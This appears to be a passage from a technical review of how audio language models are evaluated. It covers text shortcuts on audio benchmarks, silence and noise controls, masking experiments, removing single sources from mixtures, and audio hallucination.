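| | MMAU | MMAR | MMAU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right both times ("text-solvable") | 40% | 26% | 28% |
| Right only with audio ("audio-needed") | 29% | 30% | 22% |
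| Right only without audio | 5% | 8% | 8% |
| Wrong both times | 26% | 35% | 42% |

Lucky guesses also affect these categories. A model that answers 68.6 per cent of MMAU questions correctly with the clips would get a quarter of those right without them by guessing at random, so about 17 per cent of all the questions would still count as text-solvable. The observed 40 per cent is more than twice that. On MMAR, chance would produce 14 per cent, and the observed figure is 26 per cent.

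The questions that models got right only without audio give a rough idea of how often answers change arbitrarily. If arbitrary changes produced the 8 per cent of MMAU-Pro questions in this group, they could have produced about as many of the questions that models got right only with audio. Perhaps a third of the "audio-needed" questions on MMAU-Pro, and about a sixth on MMAU, would then not really have needed the audio.

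### Answers from a fragment of the clip

To test whether audio-needed questions require the whole recording, Foo and colleagues cut each clip into two to five equal pieces and asked the model the question about each piece separately. They counted a question as solvable from a fragment if the model answered correctly from at least one piece. Only 3.0 to 4.2 per cent of the questions failed this test, so they conclude that nearly 96 per cent can be solved from a fragment.

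Accepting any correct piece gives the model several attempts. The chance that at least one of N independent guesses among four options is right is

1 − 0.75^N

which is 44 per cent for two pieces and 76 per cent for five. The four ways of cutting a clip produce 14 pieces in all, and 14 guesses would include a right one 98 per cent of the time, which is more than the 96 per cent reported. Foo and colleagues do not state which number of pieces lies behind their figure, or whether they pooled all 14. Without that, the figure is weak evidence that fragments contain the answer.

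Luck probably explains less than the formula suggests, because a model's answers to one question are not independent. These are questions the model got wrong without audio, and it may well choose the same wrong option again when given an uninformative piece of the clip. One could check this by repeating the test with pieces of silence and counting how many of the questions the model answers correctly at least once.

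Averaging accuracy over all the pieces avoids the problem of repeated attempts. On the speech questions in MMAU, models averaged 67.2 per cent with the whole clip, 57.5 per cent with half of it and 39.5 per cent with none. Half a clip thus preserved about 65 per cent of the accuracy gained from the audio, compared with 82 per cent for environmental sound and 93 per cent for music. These are cautious estimates of how often a fragment is enough, because they give equal weight to the half that contains the evidence and the half that lacks it. They support the broad claim that short stretches are often enough, especially for music, but not the figure of 96 per cent.

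### The dispute over MMAU-Pro

Kumar and colleagues had already tested whether models used the audio in their own benchmark, with much more favourable results. They replaced every clip with random noise and ran four models. The last column below uses their random-guessing score of 23.4 per cent as chance. The column is approximate because their overall scores include some open answers.

| | Real audio | Noise | Fall (points) | Share of above-chance score kept |
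|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 38.7% | 34.9% | 3.8 | 75% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 51.7% | 47.2% | 4.5 | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 46.1% | 31.3% | 14.8 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 52.2% | 30.6% | 21.6 | 25% |

They take the lower scores as confirmation that all four models attend to the sound, and as a sign that the wording of the questions gives few cues. This is reasonable for the two Qwen models, but in the same table Audio Flamingo 3 lost only 4.5 points when the audio was replaced with noise, which supports nearly the opposite conclusion.

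A small drop in score when a recording is withheld or replaced doesn't establish that the model was using it. When Li, Lin and Lee attached noise to science questions that needed no audio, Phi-4-Multimodal lost 4.4 points, more than the 3.8 it lost on MMAU-Pro, where noise replaced the recordings the questions were about.

The second argument for MMAU-Pro rests on the scores of text-only models, which ranged from 16.3 to 32.9 per cent on it and were somewhat higher on three other benchmarks. The lowest score, from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is well below chance. A model that finds the questions too hard should still score near chance by guessing, so a score this low points to a problem with the format or scoring of its answers. Foo and colleagues obtained 31.2 per cent for the same model on the multiple-choice questions. They obtained a lower score than the first study for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct,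 20.3 per cent compared with 32.9. Text-only scores evidently depend a good deal on how the experimenter collects and marks the answers.

Kumar and colleagues also found that scores on their benchmark depend on how the questions are worded. When language models paraphrased the questions, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's score rose from 43.4 per cent to as much as 48.6, although the recordings had not changed. Kumar and colleagues attribute the gain to language cues in the paraphrases. This supports their decision to have people write the questions, but it also shows that the models they tested use such cues when they are present.

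Longer lists of options have been tried as a defence against elimination and guessing. On 177 questions, Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy fell from 51.4 per cent with three options to 37.8 per cent with ten. However, it scored 18 percentage points above chance with three options and 28 above with ten, so the fall may be due more to fewer lucky guesses than to a harder listening task. Reducing lucky guesses is still a good reason to use longer lists.

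### Large falls and no fall at all

Tan and Zhang (2026) report a much larger effect in *GlobeAudio*. Native speakers wrote 5,637 four-option questions about online recordings in English, Chinese, Thai, Russian, Bengali and Singlish. Qwen3-Omni-Flash, the best open model tested, answered 72.1 per cent correctly with the audio and 47.2 per cent without it, a fall of 24.9 points.

They conclude that world knowledge and shortcuts in the questions are "fundamentally insufficient" for a good score on *GlobeAudio*. This is true, but 47.2 per cent is still far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The model kept about 47 per cent of its above-chance accuracy, slightly more than the eight models kept on average on MMAU.

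A further test replaced the audio with a written transcript, and accuracy fell by 8.7 points, to about 63.4 per cent. The words alone therefore provided roughly two-thirds of the gain from audio. Tan and Zhang attribute the rest to tone of voice and other sounds that a transcript omits, but transcript errors could also explain some of it, particularly in languages that speech recognisers handle less well.

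At the other extreme, *UA-Bench* (Sun, An and colleagues, 2026) found models that did no better with a recording than with silence. The benchmark uses simulated underwater signals of 13 types, including sonar pulses, data transmissions and the noise of different vessels. A model first decides whether something transmitted the signal deliberately ("active") or gave it off as noise ("passive"). If it gets that right, it chooses the exact type. The researchers tested nine models on 2,600 clips and on silences of the same length.

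Accuracy on the exact type ranged from 2.0 to 13.1 per cent, where guessing would give 7.7. Only four models were reliably more accurate with the recording than with silence, by 0.7 to 4.7 points. Three showed no clear difference, Voxtral-Mini was 1.4 points more accurate with silence, and MiDashengLM's accuracy was identical in both conditions.

MiDashengLM also had the second-highest accuracy, at 10.3 per cent, and the highest score on a measure that weights all 13 types equally. It did just as well on silence, so these results are not evidence that it used the audio. Its answers may have varied because the wording of the questions varied from clip to clip. An exact tie over 2,600 clips could also mean that the audio never reached the language model, although the researchers report that the inputs passed their checks. Qwen2-Audio must have answered "passive" every time at the first step,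 because it got every active signal wrong and every passive one right.

The recording helped far more with the first, coarser decision than with the exact type. Audio Flamingo Next gained 29.5 points over silence on the coarser decision but only 2.3 on the exact type, and Qwen2.5-Omni gained 21.2 and 4.7 points. Both models plainly responded to the signal, since they could tell a transmission from engine noise, but they lacked the knowledge to name the type of transmission. When accuracy with audio is already close to chance, replacing the audio with silence can barely lower it, so an equal score can mean either that the model ignored the sound or that it detected something and couldn't identify it.

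### Filtered questions and a sensitivity score

One way to keep text shortcuts from inflating benchmark scores is to remove the questions that have them. *Summary of DCASE 2026 Task 5* (2026) describes a public competition that took this approach. The organisers dropped questions that a text-only model could solve, added a human check, and kept 3,000 four-option questions, called ADQA-Bench. For a related training set, they selected questions where the audio contributes strongly to the answer.

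Such a filter can only remove shortcuts that the filtering model is able to use. The no-audio scores of Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on MMAU differ by 12 points, so a question that one model gets wrong without audio may be easy for another. A filter based on a single answer per question would also discard good questions that the text model happened to guess correctly.

Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Audio Grounding and Answer Selection in Audio LLMs*, tested whether training on the selected questions makes models rely more on the recording. For each benchmark they measured accuracy with the original clips, with silence of the same length, and with clips taken at random from other questions. They then calculated

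S = A(original) − [A(silent) + A(mismatched)] / 2

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 60 per cent on the original clips, 40 on silence and 30 on mismatched clips. The last two scores average 35, so its sensitivity is 60 − 35 = 25 points. After training it scores 70, 44 and 32 per cent, and its sensitivity is 70 − 38 = 32 points. Accuracy has risen by 10 points but sensitivity by only 7, because the average score on silence and mismatched clips, where the model had no relevant sound to use, has also risen by 3.

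Training raised the accuracy of Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni by 11 to 14 points on ADQA-Bench, MMAR and the speech benchmark MMSU. Sensitivity rose by 4.5 to 9.3 points across the six pairings of model and benchmark. Cho and colleagues conclude that the training increased the use of acoustic evidence, and the figures support this. But the same subtraction as in the invented example shows that accuracy under the two controls also rose, by 4 to 8 points on average. This means that 35 to 64 per cent of each improvement in accuracy remained when the model was given silence or the wrong clip. The training seems to have made the models better both at using the sound and at answering without it.

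On MMAU, by contrast, Qwen2-Audio's accuracy fell by 1.1 points and its sensitivity by 9.1, which means that its accuracy without the right clip rose by about 8 points. The ordinary score alone would have shown almost no change.

Averaging the two controls makes the score less dependent on the quirks of either, but it hides differences between them. A model that scores 35 per cent on both silence and mismatched clips gets the same sensitivity as one that scores 45 per cent on silence and 25 per cent on mismatched clips. The second model may be answering wrongly because it is using the mismatched audio, which is better evidence of listening. Reporting the two control scores separately would show this difference.

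### Gains from post-training that persist on silence

Developers often give audio language models further training, called post-training, on questions with known answers. In *What Does LALM Post-training Learn?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the resulting improvement comes from better audio perception. They trained two models with four methods on about 10,400 multiple-choice questions, then measured each model's improvement over its original version with real audio and with silence.

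The largest gain came from GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question and favours those that score above the group's average. It raised Qwen2-Audio's MMAU score by 14.8 points with real audio and by 11.2 points with silence. Models released by other groups showed similar patterns, and the table gives their gains on MMAU.

| | Gain with real audio | Gain with silence |
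|---|---|---|
| R1-AQA | 23.4 | 17.2 |
| Audio-Reasoner | 20.5 | 18.4 |
| AudioMCQ | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Ke-Omni-R-7B | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Omni-R1 | 4.2 | 1.5 |

AudioMCQ's developers trained it partly on questions selected for their strong dependence on audio, but it still improved more on silence than on the recordings. In the last two rows, about two-thirds of the gain disappeared when silence replaced the recordings, so Chen and colleagues' description of the two gains as closely aligned for almost every model is too strong for those rows.

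They also trained the models with silence in place of every recording, then tested them on real audio. With GRPO, Qwen2-Audio still gained 7.6 points on MMAU, about half as much as it gained from training on real recordings. A model can evidently learn something useful for MMAU from post-training without any sound, but the rest of the gain required real audio.

The models learned, in part, to choose from the listed options. Before training, 17.2 per cent of Qwen2-Audio's MMAU answers matched none of the options, and GRPO reduced this to 7.6 per cent. Chen and colleagues do not report the same figures for silence, where they would be especially useful because a model that responds to silence by saying it hears nothing gets no marks. If training teaches it to pick an option instead, its score on silence will rise even if it has learned no new shortcut.

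One example of a text shortcut involves a ten-second clip of someone whistling a tune, with four nursery rhymes as options. The original model wrongly chose "London Bridge Is Falling Down", while the trained model correctly chose "Mary Had a Little Lamb". The trained model chose the same rhyme when silence replaced the whistling. Asked to name the tune without any options, it answered "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star". It gave that answer to all four rewordings of the question that mentioned a nursery rhyme or children's song, with both the real clip and silence, and never to the two that didn't, so the wording seems to have produced the answer.

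Removing the answer options shrank the gains almost everywhere. Qwen2-Audio's gain from GRPO fell from 14.8 points to 2.3, and R1-AQA's gain of 23.4 points became a loss of 0.9. Removing the options from training as well did not restore the gains. But open questions are much harder, and Qwen2-Audio scored only 27.1 per cent on them before training. A modest improvement in audio perception might help a model choose between four tunes but not name one without options.

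The whistling clip is also less typical than its prominence suggests. Chen and colleagues examined 122 MMAU questions that Qwen2-Audio got right only after GRPO training, excluding those that the original model got right under either control. When silence replaced the recording, the trained model still answered 53 correctly but got 69, more than half, wrong. Some of those 69 answers may have changed only because silence disturbs answers. The researchers class 62 of the 69 as cases where the sound was only a secondary cue for choosing among options, because the model also failed without the answer options. But choosing among options by their match to a sound still uses the sound. The evidence supports the researchers' warning that a higher score need not mean better hearing, but calling the gains from audio marginal, as they do, goes too far.

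### When a blind guess is a hallucination

A model's score without audio depends on both the model and the benchmark. Among the eight models that Foo and colleagues tested, Audio Flamingo 3 kept 72 per cent of its above-chance accuracy on MMAU without audio, while DeSTA-2.5 kept 8 per cent. On MMAR, Audio Flamingo 3 kept only 24 per cent. A claim that MMAU is 45 per cent solvable from text should therefore name the model, and a claim that Audio Flamingo 3 doesn't use the audio should name the benchmark.

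These tests also measure shortcuts more than hallucination. Tan and Zhang told their models to reply with a single letter and no explanation, so a model with no recording had no permitted way to report that it was missing. Picking the most likely option is a shortcut, but it is hardly a claim to have heard anything. The same holds for choosing "Mary Had a Little Lamb" from four rhymes when the clip is silent. If the model had written that someone was whistling the tune, that would have been an audio hallucination.

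On the 625 open questions in MMAU-Pro, eight models averaged 66.0 per cent with the audio and 67.9 per cent without it. Foo and colleagues suggest that the audio sometimes acts as a distraction. It is at least as likely that the judge, a text model that compares each response with a reference answer, gave good marks to plausible prose. Some of those responses may have described sounds the models never received, and others may have offered only general knowledge. The scores don't distinguish between the two, so telling them apart would require reading the responses and counting the claims about sound.

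## Masking, added noise and removal of a single sound

Withholding a recording can show that a model's answers depend on the audio, but not which sound they depend on. Suppose a model reports a dog in a clip of steady rain and a single bark, and stops reporting one when silence replaces the clip. The model may have detected the bark, or it may have guessed from the rain because rainy recordings in its training data often had dogs in them. Removing only the bark distinguishes these explanations, because a model that guessed from the rain should still report a dog.

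Editing only part of a clip also leaves other claims to check. The model's answer about the rain should stay the same when the bark is removed. If it changes too, the edit may have disturbed the model in some general way. The edited clip is also closer to an ordinary recording than a file of zeros is. Khalooei and Sabokrou object to blank audio for this reason, since a changed answer could mean either that the evidence was absent or that the input was malformed.

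### The steps of a partial edit

The procedure has four steps:

1. Identify the evidence, meaning the part of the recording on which the claim would have to rest.
2. Edit that part and leave the rest alone.
3. Ask the same question again, in the same words.
4. Make an equally large edit somewhere else in the original clip, ask once more and compare.

Khalooei and Sabokrou tested "yes" answers to questions about whether a sound was present by removing the audio that best supported them. They slid a window of two or four seconds along the clip and scored each position with CLAP, a model that matches sounds to written descriptions. They then cut nearly all the energy in the best-matching window, with a 50-millisecond fade at each edge, and repeated the question. In one clip of laughter, this lowered the probability of "yes" from 0.905 to 0.133. Silencing a random window of the same length did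 not change the answer.

Most cases were less clear. Removing the best-matching four-second window changed 62.5 per cent of Audio Flamingo 3's correct "yes" answers to "no", compared with 41.5 per cent for a random window. The figures were 7.4 and 3.9 per cent for Qwen2.5-Omni, and 3.3 and 2.2 per cent for Qwen2-Audio. Without the fourth step, the comparison with random windows, Audio Flamingo 3 would appear to depend on the located sound in 62.5 per cent of cases, even though removing a random window changed its answers about two-thirds as often.

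The models' default answers probably account for much of this. With or without a recording, Audio Flamingo 3 tends to answer "no" on this test and Qwen2-Audio tends to answer "yes", so almost any disturbance can switch the first model to "no", but very few can switch the second. The random window is also an imperfect control because it sometimes overlaps the sound in question, and always does if the sound is continuous, like rain. When Khalooei and Sabokrou removed windows one after another until the answer changed, starting with the best match reduced the amount they had to remove much more for brief sounds than for continuous ones.

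Silencing a sound can have little effect because the model does not use the sound or because CLAP located it wrongly. To distinguish these cases, Khalooei and Sabokrou inserted sounds at known positions in clips that lacked them, and kept the 608 mixtures to which Qwen2-Audio answered "yes". Silencing the true position changed 16.8 per cent of the answers, compared with 10.5 per cent for the position CLAP identified and 3.1 per cent for a random window. CLAP missed the inserted sound completely in a quarter of the mixtures. Its location errors therefore explain part of the weak effect, but 83 per cent of the answers stayed "yes" even without the inserted sound.

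Because the model tends to answer "yes", it would probably have done so for many of those mixtures before the sound was added. The reverse experiment avoids this problem by starting from clips where the model correctly answered "no". Adding the sound changed 73.1 per cent of these answers to "yes". Qwen2-Audio can evidently respond to a sound when it isn't already answering "yes", although the proper comparison would be to add an unrelated sound at the same loudness.

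The size of the edit matters as well as its place. Silencing the whole clip separated hallucinations from correct "yes" answers better than silencing the best four seconds. The whole-clip edit scored 0.721 and the four-second edit 0.613, where the score is the chance that a test ranks a random hallucination as more suspect than a random correct answer, and guessing gives 0.5. Khalooei and Sabokrou attribute the difference to the amount removed. They fitted a line to the effect of removing random windows and extended it to the whole clip. They predicted that the probability of "yes" would fall by an average of 0.067, and it fell by 0.071.

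That closely matches the average, but it doesn't directly explain why blank audio separates false claims from true ones better. The evidence that location matters is more convincing. For edits of the same length, removing the best-matching window lowered Qwen2-Audio's confidence by 0.041 on average, and removing a random one lowered it by 0.016.

### Adding noise by degrees

An experimenter who doesn't know where the evidence is can cover the entire recording with noise and raise its level step by step. The signal-to-noise ratio, or SNR, compares the average power of the two:

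SNR in decibels = 10 × log₁₀(signal power / noise power)

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, the signal has 100 times the noise's power. At 0 dB the two are equal, and at −20 dB the noise has 100 times the signal's power.

A signal-to-noise ratio averaged over a whole clip can mislead for brief sounds. If a ten-second clip is silent except for a half-second bark, all the signal's power falls in a twentieth of the clip. The ratio during the bark is then 13 dB higher than the average, so an average of −20 dB means −7 dB during the bark. Noise of this kind makes evidence harder to hear but does not necessarily remove it.

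In *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models*, Mousavi, Jain and colleagues (2025) added white noise to audio clips at five levels from 20 to −20 dB. They tested Qwen2.5-Omni and a version of Audio Flamingo 3 that writes out its reasoning on questions from MMAU, MMAR and the four tracks of SAKURA (animals, language, gender and emotion). Each model had to reason step by step before answering. A text model then rated how closely this reasoning matched the audio model's reasoning about the clean clip, from 1 (contradictory) to 5 (the same meaning).

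Both models' answers got much worse only below 0 dB. At −20 dB, where Mousavi and colleagues describe the audio as nearly indistinguishable from pure noise, Audio Flamingo 3 still reasoned about sounds as though it had heard them, while Qwen2.5-Omni often wrote that it could hear no signal.

The ratings show a smaller contrast than these descriptions suggest.

| | Audio Flamingo 3 | Qwen2.5-Omni |
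|---|---|---|
| MMAU, noise at 20 dB | 4.44 | 4.33 |
| MMAU, noise at −20 dB | 3.57 | 3.22 |
| MMAU, silence throughout | 3.65 | 3.39 |
| SAKURA animals, noise at 20 dB | 4.41 | 4.58 |
| SAKURA animals, noise at −20 dB | 2.89 | 2.45 |
| SAKURA animals, silence throughout | 3.01 | 2.35 |

Audio Flamingo 3 kept closer to its original reasoning on all six sets of questions at −20 dB, but only by 0.27 to 0.52 points. The rating is an indirect measure of hallucination. A model that invents a different scene each time would get a low score, but one that reasons only from the wording of the question and the options would get a high score without claiming to hear anything. Many MMAU questions allow that kind of reasoning, which may be why both models score higher there than on the animal questions. Counting the sounds each model claimed to hear would have measured hallucination more directly.

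Audio Flamingo 3's reasoning resembled the original about as closely when given silence as when given a signal buried in noise at −20 dB, so the model probably was not picking out faint sounds that a person would miss.

Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *SEE*, found a different turning point. They tested three models, including Qwen2.5-Omni, and performance fell more steeply once the SNR dropped below about 10 dB. Their tasks included transcription, which needs every word, while a multiple-choice question may need only one. Mousavi and colleagues also measured in steps of 10 dB, so they could locate the turning point only roughly. In *AudioJudge* (2025), GPT-4o-Audio compared spoken replies under white noise and kept 73 to 93 per cent of its verdicts at 1 dB, depending on the original verdict.

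None of this stability is a fault in itself. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) distinguishes robustness, which is stable behaviour when the relevant content has not changed, from hallucination, which concerns whether an answer has support in the particular input. A good model should keep reporting the dog while the bark is audible and admit uncertainty once it isn't. The same flat line on a graph is robustness at 10 dB and possibly hallucination at −20 dB. Finding the boundary requires people to listen to the noisy clips and report when they lose the sound. (Mousavi has since worked on training models to refuse at that point, with Mousavi, Ivry and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorPrompt*.)

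### Masking in time and frequency

Mousavi and colleagues also silenced scattered chunks of each recording. Both models remained stable until more than 60 per cent of the audio was removed. This is weak evidence that the models use only a small part of a clip, because scattered pieces of a cow's moo are still recognisable as a cow. The same caution applies to Foo and colleagues' finding that fragments were often sufficient.

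A second test silenced either the speech or the background sounds in clips whose questions require both. The models shifted their reasoning towards whichever remained, and their answers got worse in both cases. Mousavi and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on speech. The shift also shows that the models are somewhat sensitive to the audio, since reasoning based on the question alone would not have changed.

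An experimenter who wants to delete one sound but keep another that occurs at the same moment has to select frequencies as well as times. *What Did the MLLM Hear?* (Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues, September 2026) does this with a method called STAG, which estimates which part of a recording supports each word in a model's caption. The model's internal scores for the word at each audio position indicate when the evidence occurs. To find the relevant frequencies, the researchers remove one of ten frequency bands at a time from the whole recording and measure how far the word's probability falls. They then multiply the two profiles to get a map of the evidence over time and frequency.

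They tested the maps on Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, with 100 clips from each of four collections. The model's captions mentioned 1,025 sound events. For each event, they deleted the region STAG had identified and asked for a new caption. The new caption omitted the event in 59.5 per cent of cases. They also measured the probability the model assigned to the original caption after the deletion. The probability of the event's words fell by at least half in 44.6 per cent of cases.

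However, the deletions were large and far from selective. On average, they covered 26.0 per cent of the time-frequency map and removed 37.3 per cent of the recording's energy. Confidence fell most for the chosen event, but it also fell for the other events in the caption. The average change in log-probability was −0.925 for the chosen event and −0.562 for the others, so the typical probability dropped to about 40 per cent of its original value for the chosen event and 57 per cent for the others.

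Comparing the chosen event with others in the same clip is a useful control, but it doesn't replace deleting an equally large part of the map elsewhere. A caption is one sentence, and any substantial edit may lead the model to mention different sounds. If deleting a random 26 per cent of the map made the event vanish in 40 per cent of cases, the 59.5 per cent would be much less impressive than if the random rate were 10 per cent. The new captions are a more independent test than the confidence measure, which is partly circular because STAG chooses frequencies whose removal lowers the probability of the word.

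The event was still reported in the other 40.5 per cent of cases, or about 415 events. Some of these claims may have come from the prior, since a model that has just described a farmyard may mention a cow whether or not it hears one. STAG may also have located some sounds wrongly. In the collections that mark when each sound occurs, the time covered by both STAG's estimate and the marking was, on average, only 39 to 54 per cent of the time covered by either. Its maps also use the same frequencies for the whole of a sound, which suits a beep better than a siren. Even when a sound is located correctly, deleting it can leave enough behind, such as an echo, for the model to recognise it. The deletion result alone does not show how many of the 415 events each cause explains. Inserting sounds at known places, as Khalooei and Sabokrou did, would help.

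### Removing one source from a mixture

If the experimenter builds the mixture from separate recordings, leaving one out removes its sound exactly, including the parts that overlap with other sounds. The experimenter doesn't have to guess where the sound is. In November 2026, *Right Answers, Inconsistent Evidence* (Zhang, Li and Du) used this method to audit eight open models.

The test sounds were 192 clips from ESC-50, a collection of five-second environmental sounds, arranged in 64 groups of three different sounds. Each model was asked whether a given sound was present when it was mixed with one or both of the others in its group, at three loudness levels and with full or partial overlap. This made 3,456 mixtures per model. The models correctly said that the sound was present in 18,911 cases, and the audit covers only these.

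The researchers then removed the queried sound, put it back, removed each other sound in turn, and asked the same question about every version. They recorded the score behind the answer as well as the answer itself:

M = log p(present) − log p(absent)

The model answers "present" when M is above zero. A model that has registered the queried sound should score every version containing it higher than the version without it.

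One mixture of a creaking door and footsteps shows why the answer alone is not enough. Qwen3-Omni-30B correctly reported the creak.

| Version | Is the creak there? | M | Probability of "present" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creak and footsteps | Yes | 3.63 | 97% |
| Footsteps only | No | 2.87 | 95% |
| Creak only | Yes | 0.88 | 71% |

Removing the creak lowered the score, so by a simple check the answer would seem to depend on it. But removing the footsteps lowered the score much further. The model was more confident of a creaking door when given only the footsteps than when given only the creak. No threshold can fix this, because any threshold low enough to accept the creak alone would also accept the footsteps alone. Zhang, Li and Du call this a ranking failure.

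For comparison, an invented case has scores of 4.0 for the full mixture, 3.5 for the creak alone and 1.0 for the footsteps alone. With the usual threshold of zero, the model still answers that a creak is present when only the footsteps remain. That answer is false, but the scores are in the right order, and a threshold of 2 would classify all three versions correctly. In signal detection theory, this is an error in the criterion (the placement of the threshold) rather than a failure to distinguish the sounds.

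The table shows how often four different checks raised an alarm. All percentages are shares of the 18,911 correct answers.

| What the check looks for | Alarms | True ordering conflicts among them |
|---|---|---|
| The score fails to fall when the queried sound goes | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| The answer stays "present" when the queried sound goes | 27.3% | 5.6% |
| The answer is wrong for any edited version | 30.8% | 6.3% |
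| Scores are in the wrong order | 6.3% | 6.3% |

The third check, the answer-flip rule, flagged 30.8 per cent of correct answers. For most of these (24.5 per cent of all correct answers), a different threshold for answering "yes" would have classified every version of the mixture correctly. Most of the flags therefore reflect a model that answers "yes" too readily. The same models answered "yes" to 23.6 per cent of a separate set of questions about sounds that were in none of the recordings.

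Repairable errors are still hallucinations to the user. If the model reports a creak when there are only footsteps, the report is false whatever the order of the scores. These errors differ from the others in how they can be fixed. A single new threshold might not fix the whole 24.5 per cent, because a mixture counts as repairable if any threshold would correct it, and that threshold may differ between mixtures.

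Checking only whether the score falls when the queried sound is removed errs in the other direction. It misses 42.5 per cent of the ordering conflicts, including the one with the door and footsteps.

Ranking failures became more common as the queried sound got quieter. On questions that a model answered correctly at every level, the rate rose from 4.9 per cent when the queried sound was 5 dB louder than the other sounds to 8.4 per cent when it was 5 dB quieter. Removing a sound also makes a clip quieter, so the researchers repeated the test with every version adjusted to equal loudness and found a similar rise, from 5.2 to 8.0 per cent. The failure rate also varied by sound category, from 0.8 per cent of correct answers in the best fifth of categories to 22.3 per cent in the worst fifth. Most of this gap remained with different recordings of the same categories.

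A model's accuracy was a poor predictor of its failure rate. Qwen2-Audio ranked third of the eight models for accuracy but had the second-highest failure rate, at 9.1 per cent. Step-Audio 2 mini had the highest, at 15.6 per cent.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Zhang, Li and Du also ran an artificial detector that responded only to the combined loudness of the sounds and could not tell them apart. It failed only 45.0 per cent of the time, because removing the queried sound often reduced the loudness most. A failure rate of 6.3 per cent is far lower, which suggests the models do much better overall than a loudness meter. But one correctly ordered set of scores does not show that a model recognised the sound.

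### The dog and the rain under all three edits

The table shows the effect of the three edits on answers about the clip with the dog and the rain. The question is always "Is there a dog?", and the figures are invented probabilities that each of three kinds of model answers "yes".

| Version of the clip | Best answer | Uses the bark | Uses the bark but says "yes" too readily | Guesses from the rain |
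|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Noise at 0 dB | Yes, if the bark is audible | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Noise at −20 dB | Can't tell, if it is not | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Fifth second silenced | No | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Eighth second silenced | Yes | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Dog recording left out | No | 0.06 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Rain recording left out | Yes | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.80 |

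All three models answer correctly on the original recording, and their answers barely differ with noise at 0 dB. At −20 dB the first model's confidence drops. The third model's confidence stays high, but this result alone doesn't show why. It might be responding to the rain, the wording of the question or the hiss, which resembles rain.

Silencing the fifth second removes the bark and one second of rain, though losing the rain hardly matters. Silencing the eighth second serves as the control. With the fifth second silenced, the first model's answer changes to "no". The second model still answers "yes", so a check on answers alone would put it in the same class as the third. However, its probability of "yes" falls from 0.99 to 0.70, while silencing the eighth second leaves that probability unchanged.

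Leaving out whole recordings reveals an ordering conflict in the third model, which gives a higher probability of a dog to the rain alone (0.93) than to the dog alone (0.80). The second model's scores are in the right order, and a threshold of 0.9 would correct its answers for every version except perhaps the one at −20 dB, where it has no "can't tell" option.

The same edits should also be tested with the question "Is there rain?". If silencing the bark changed that answer too, the result for the dog would be suspect. White noise is a poor edit for this question because it can sound like rain, so a model that answers "yes" because of the noise will seem to have detected the original rain.

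### How the edit itself can mislead

An edit that removes something from a recording also adds something, and Li, Lin and Lee found that even added silence can disturb a model's answers. Zhang, Tian and colleagues found that standard noise removal helped audio language models only slightly and sometimes made their performance worse, presumably because tools designed to make recordings sound better to people leave traces that disturb a model. Separation software may cause the same problem when it is used to remove a sound from a real recording, where the original sources are not available.

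Filling the gap with noise has a different drawback. When louder noise interrupts a steady texture, such as rain, people often hear the texture continue behind it. *Illusory sound texture reveals multi-second statistical completion in auditory scene analysis* describes experiments in which silent gaps of 200 milliseconds between the texture and the noise removed this illusion. The silence gave listeners evidence that the texture had stopped, which a masking noise never does. An experimenter who fills the gap with noise should therefore not mark "the rain continues" as an invention. Running both versions is better, because an effect that appears with both silence and noise is less likely to come from what fills the gap.

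Overlapping sounds are harder to remove separately. Silencing the fifth second of the clip removes some of the rain along with the bark, and deleting the bark's frequencies also removes the rain at those frequencies. Similarly, when Sun and colleagues silenced the audio tied to the invented goat, the water disappeared too. The problem is worst for long sounds that cover many frequencies, such as rain, because no region of the clip contains all of the rain and nothing else. Mixing separate recordings avoids the problem, but the result is artificial, since a bark added on a computer may not have the echo it would have in a real wet garden.

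An edited clip may also differ from the model's training data. Ordinary recordings rarely contain a gap in the frequency range or a burst of noise a hundred times stronger than the signal. *Escape the Language Prior* (2026), which compares masking guided by the model's attention with random masking of the same duration, acknowledges that its measurements include any effect of this difference. An edit of the same size elsewhere controls for the effect only if the two edits are about equally unusual. For example, four seconds of silence is more unusual in the middle of loud traffic than in a quiet room.

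A model can sometimes reasonably infer the sound that the experimenter removed. If someone in the clip shouts "Stop barking!", it is still sensible to conclude that there is a dog after the bark is deleted. People go further and hear the missing sound. *Effects of Stimulus Complexity on the Phonemic Restoration Effect* describes Richard Warren's classic demonstration, in which a cough replaced one speech sound in a sentence and listeners reported that the sentence was intact. A model that fills in the missing part of a word is doing what human listeners do, and its transcript may well match what the speaker said.

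Experimenters therefore have to word the question so that it separates hearing a sound from inferring its source. Once a bark has been removed, the right answer to "Can you hear a bark?" is no, but the evidence may still support answering "Is there probably a dog?" with "probably, because someone is telling it to stop." Experimenters can reduce this problem by choosing sounds that the rest of the clip doesn't imply, which pairing ESC-50 recordings at random mostly achieves. They can also play the edited clip to people who have not heard the original. If those listeners also report a dog, the model's "yes" is poor evidence of hallucination.

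## False cues in questions, speech, text and video

Removing a sound from a clip tests whether a model's claim depends on that sound. The reverse experiment keeps the sound and adds a cue that contradicts it, to see whether the model follows the sound or the cue. For a clip that contains only a doorbell, the cue could be a question about when the cat meows, a speaker in the recording who says they hear a cat, a written description that mentions a cat, or a video of a cat with its mouth open.

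A wrong answer is weak evidence that a false cue misled the model unless the model answers correctly without the cue, so the experimenter has to test both conditions. A harmless cue, such as an unrelated description, is also a useful control because any addition to the input can change the answer.

A model might follow a false cue because its language prior makes the sound likely in that scene. It might defer to the user, whose question assumes the sound is present. Or it might trust another source, such as a witness or a transcript, more than the audio. If the language prior is responsible, the model should accept plausible sounds much more often than implausible ones. Deference should weaken when the user no longer implies that the sound is present, and trust should weaken when the prompt describes the source as unreliable.

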